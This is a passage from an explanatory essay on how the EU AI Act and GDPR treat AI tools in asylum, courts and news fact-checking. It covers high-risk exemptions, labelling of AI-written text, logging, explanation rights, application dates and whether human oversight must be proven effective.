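The list includes tools that help judges or arbitrators research and interpret facts and law and apply the law to a case. It doesn't include lawyers' research tools, because lawyers aren't judicial authorities, so it leaves out the software that produces most invented citations.

Annex III does not list fact-checking, although a wrong verdict during a flood could kill someone. It does list systems meant to influence elections or how people vote. That probably doesn't cover a tool meant only to inform voters, but it might cover a campaign's own "fact-checker".

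### Could an asylum summariser be exempt?

Under Article 6(3), a system on the list is not classed as high-risk if it poses no significant risk, for instance because it doesn't materially influence decisions. The European Commission's *Article 6* page gives four grounds for this exception: the system performs a narrow procedural task, improves work a person has already finished, detects patterns in past decisions, or does preparatory work for an assessment. None of these grounds applies to a system that profiles people.

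The differences between exempt and high-risk tools can be small. Mr Tesfaye, the invented claimant, gave two dates for his arrest. Under the draft guidelines, software that highlights the different wording in his two statements could be exempt, but not software that marks the difference as a credibility concern. A checker that looks for errors in an official's finished decision could also be exempt, as long as it doesn't propose a substantially different result.

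The European Commission's *Migration, asylum and border control management* page repeats the draft's examples and lists neutral interview summaries as a preparatory task. A summariser loses the exemption if it adds anything the applicant did not say, assesses credibility, or connects the statements to the law.

This seems too generous, mainly because a summary has to leave things out. Under the draft, filing software doesn't qualify for the exemption for narrow procedural tasks if it hides documents or sorts them into "useful" and "less useful". Leaving a sentence out of a summary is the same kind of choice. A summary that omits Mr Tesfaye's explanation of the two dates may change the outcome, even though it adds nothing and makes no explicit judgement of credibility. The draft also says the exemptions should be read narrowly, and a recital (an explanatory note in the Act) describes the effect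 of preparatory work on the later assessment as "very low". That description is hard to apply to a summary of the claimant's main evidence.

The rule on added elements also leaves unclear whether a tool is judged by its intended purpose or its actual behaviour. No provider intends its summariser to invent facts, so if only the intended purpose counts, a tool that invents something in every twentieth summary could stay exempt. Almost any language model would fail a test of actual behaviour, since all of them invent something occasionally. Providers could reasonably be required to show that inventions and important omissions are rare, but the draft's example does not require evidence of either.

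An argument for the exemption is that high-risk status brings a lot of paperwork, and a caseworker who reads the whole transcript may use the summary only as a reminder. The draft lets providers cite the human role as evidence that a task is preparatory, but the provider would be relying on how busy officials behave after it has sold the tool. The exemption also no longer applies if the summariser belongs to a larger system whose combined output influences decisions, such as one that also suggests which country evidence applies.

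The provider decides for itself whether its system is exempt. It must document its reasons, register the system in an EU database, and show the reasons to national authorities on request. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) simplified the registration in July 2026, removing, among other things, the short summary of why the provider considers the system exempt. Entries for asylum tools are in a part of the database that the public can't see, so a refused claimant's lawyer would struggle to find out that a provider had claimed an exemption, let alone challenge it.

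### When AI-written text needs a label

News fact-checkers are subject to a different rule. Under Article 50(4), a deployer that publishes text to inform the public on matters of public interest must disclose if AI generated or altered it. The deployer doesn't have to disclose this if the text has undergone human review or editorial control and someone holds editorial responsibility for its publication.

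The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) define review as a deliberate examination of the substance by someone with relevant knowledge and judgement. The review must at least include checking the facts. Correcting the spelling, an editor's quick approval, a written policy or a check by another AI system doesn't count. If AI makes substantive changes after the editor signs off, the exception no longer applies. Someone must also hold legal responsibility for the publication, and readers should be able to find the responsible party's contact details easily.

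By these standards, an editor publishing a batch of overnight fact-checks would need to label them after only skimming them, but not after opening the sources and checking the claims.

AI-written Community Notes are harder to classify. The volunteers who rate them don't need to know the subject, and none holds editorial responsibility. X would therefore probably have to label notes by its own AI writer. A hobbyist's AI writer might not need a label, because the Act doesn't cover personal, non-professional use. Answers that a chatbot gives privately to one user aren't published, so this rule doesn't apply to them. (The provider must still make clear that the user is talking to an AI, unless that is obvious.)

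A weather service that posts an AI-written storm warning must label it unless someone has reviewed it. But police may be able to publish an AI-written terrorism warning without review or a label if a law authorises that use of AI to prevent crime.

The guidelines set no minimum review time and no minimum share of errors that reviewers must catch. Suppose ten of a newsroom's 100 AI-written articles each contain a serious error, and its editors catch a third of these errors, about the same share as the physicians who reviewed AI-drafted replies. Six or seven faulty articles would then be published without a label. Without review, all ten would be published, but with a label. The review leaves readers better off only if catching those errors helps them more than the caution a label would have prompted.

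Fines for a breach can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* page. The guidelines aren't binding, and the EU's Court of Justice ultimately decides what counts as review.

### Records and explanations

High-risk systems must automatically record events while they run. Providers and deployers must keep the logs they control for at least six months, and providers must keep the technical documentation for ten years. An auditor could use the logs to find out when a system ran and what went wrong.

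The logs required by the AI Act may contain little about the reviewer. The Act requires logs to identify the people who verified a result only for remote biometric identification. An auditor of asylum summaries would want the original summary, the caseworker's corrections and the final decision, but a system could comply without recording the corrections. The six-month minimum for keeping logs is also short for asylum cases, because an office that deletes them at that point may do so before a refused claimant's appeal is heard. Article 26 also requires a retention period suited to the system's purpose, which is a good argument for keeping the logs until the last appeal ends.

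Since the July amendments, national authorities that protect fundamental rights, such as equality bodies, can request documentation through the regulator that supervises the AI system. The regulator must obtain it from the provider or deployer if necessary.

The Act gives the people affected two rights. A deployer must tell them that it is using a high-risk system to make or assist a decision about them, which the Home Office doesn't do for asylum claimants in Britain. After a decision with legal or similarly serious effects, Article 86 lets them ask for a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Mr Tesfaye could learn that officials had used a summary, but he might not get the summary itself. He would have a better chance of getting it by requesting his personal data under data protection law. If the summariser were exempt from the high-risk class, he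 would have neither right under the Act.

### When a person's part is only nominal

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects. It makes exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions authorised by law. Under the first two, the person can contest the decision and demand that a human intervene.

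Article 22 applies to decisions based "solely" on automated processing, but under regulators' guidance an organisation cannot avoid it by having an employee approve whatever the computer decides. The guidance requires a reviewer who has the authority and competence to change the decision and who considers all the relevant data.

An appeal court in Amsterdam took a similar view in 2023, in a case about drivers whose accounts Uber had closed for suspected fraud. Uber said that its staff had reviewed the cases. The court found the staff's involvement little more than symbolic, partly because Uber hadn't shown what qualifications or knowledge they had.

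Later that year, the Court of Justice considered a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency whose scores banks use when deciding on loans. SCHUFA argued that the bank made the decision. The Court ruled that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. In 2025, in a case about Dun & Bradstreet Austria, it added that people subject to such decisions are entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data, and that a mathematical formula isn't enough.

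It is unclear how far this reasoning extends to summaries, because a neutral summary, unlike a credit score, doesn't point the official towards an answer. If the official reads the transcript, Article 22 almost certainly doesn't apply. If officials routinely decide from the summary alone, a lawyer could cite the SCHUFA ruling, but would have to persuade a court that selecting facts is close enough to scoring a person. The cases are more useful as a guide to what evidence to keep. An organisation that relies on human review should be able to show who the reviewers were, what they knew and what they looked at.

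### When the rules apply

The AI Act's high-risk rules were due to start on 2 August 2026. The European Parliament and Council postponed them because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready:

| Rule | Date of application |
|---|---|
| Labels on AI-written text of public interest | 2 August 2026 |
| High-risk uses in Annex III, including asylum and courts | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products, such as some medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
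| High-risk systems for public authorities that were already in use | 2 August 2030 at the latest |

For systems already on the market, the new rules generally apply only after a significant change to the design. The last row sets a final deadline for public authorities, even without such a change. An asylum office that starts using a high-risk tool in November 2027 could have until August 2030 to comply, unless the tool's design changes significantly before then. Switching to a new language model might count as a significant change.

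Article 86 of the AI Act wasn't postponed in the same way, but it probably has no practical effect yet, because no system is legally high-risk until the classification rules apply. Article 22 of the GDPR already applies.

### Does anyone have to prove that oversight works?

Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act do not expressly require organisations to measure what share of errors their reviewers catch. For example, two asylum offices could use the same summariser, train their caseworkers, give them authority to reject a summary and keep logs. If caseworkers caught 80% of serious errors in one office and 20% in the other, both offices could still appear to comply.

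*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) explains that it is hard to define when oversight is "effective", or when overseers understand a system well enough, and that testing for either will be complicated. It may also happen that neither the vendor nor the company using a system takes responsibility for compliance. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, by an adviser to companies that use high-risk systems, reports that many treat compliance as the vendor's job and lack evidence of how they monitor their systems.

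Article 14 of the Act requires that people can "effectively" oversee the system, and other articles require providers to test it and manage its risks. A strict regulator could argue that these provisions require measuring oversight, because nobody can otherwise know whether it is effective. But Article 14 also states that oversight shall "aim" to prevent or minimise risks, so a company could reply that it only has to make a reasonable attempt.

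Defenders of the Act expect technical standards to supply the missing tests. A company that follows an official harmonised standard is presumed to comply with the requirements it covers. Both asylum offices would pass a standard that required only training certificates and a stop button, but the second would fail one that required a trial with planted errors.

The standards are late, which is one reason for the new dates. The July amendments also require the Commission to issue guidelines on the high-risk requirements, including Articles 14 and 26. Its guidelines on which systems are high-risk were due in February 2026 but appeared only as a draft in May. The newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded reports in *Draft High-Risk Guidelines* that the final version is scheduled for the end of 2026. Some national authorities have already published their own guidance, such as the *Human oversight guideline*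 on Article 14 from Spain's AI regulator.

A single pass mark wouldn't suit every use, because the share of errors that reviewers catch varies so much with the kind of error. A standard could instead prescribe how to run the trial and require a new one when the model changes. Small organisations would struggle to recruit enough reviewers for a reliable result, so the provider could run the main trial and each deployer a smaller one. However, the provider's volunteers may be less hurried than the people who do the work.

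Some critics would require evidence that oversight works before a system is used. *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, takes up the researcher Ben Green's proposal to replace reliance on individual overseers with "institutional oversight". An agency would have to justify and evaluate a system, then submit it for democratic review and approval. Before using the summariser on real claims, an asylum office would have to show that its caseworkers catch the tool's serious errors. If they didn't, the office would have to improve the tool or do without it.
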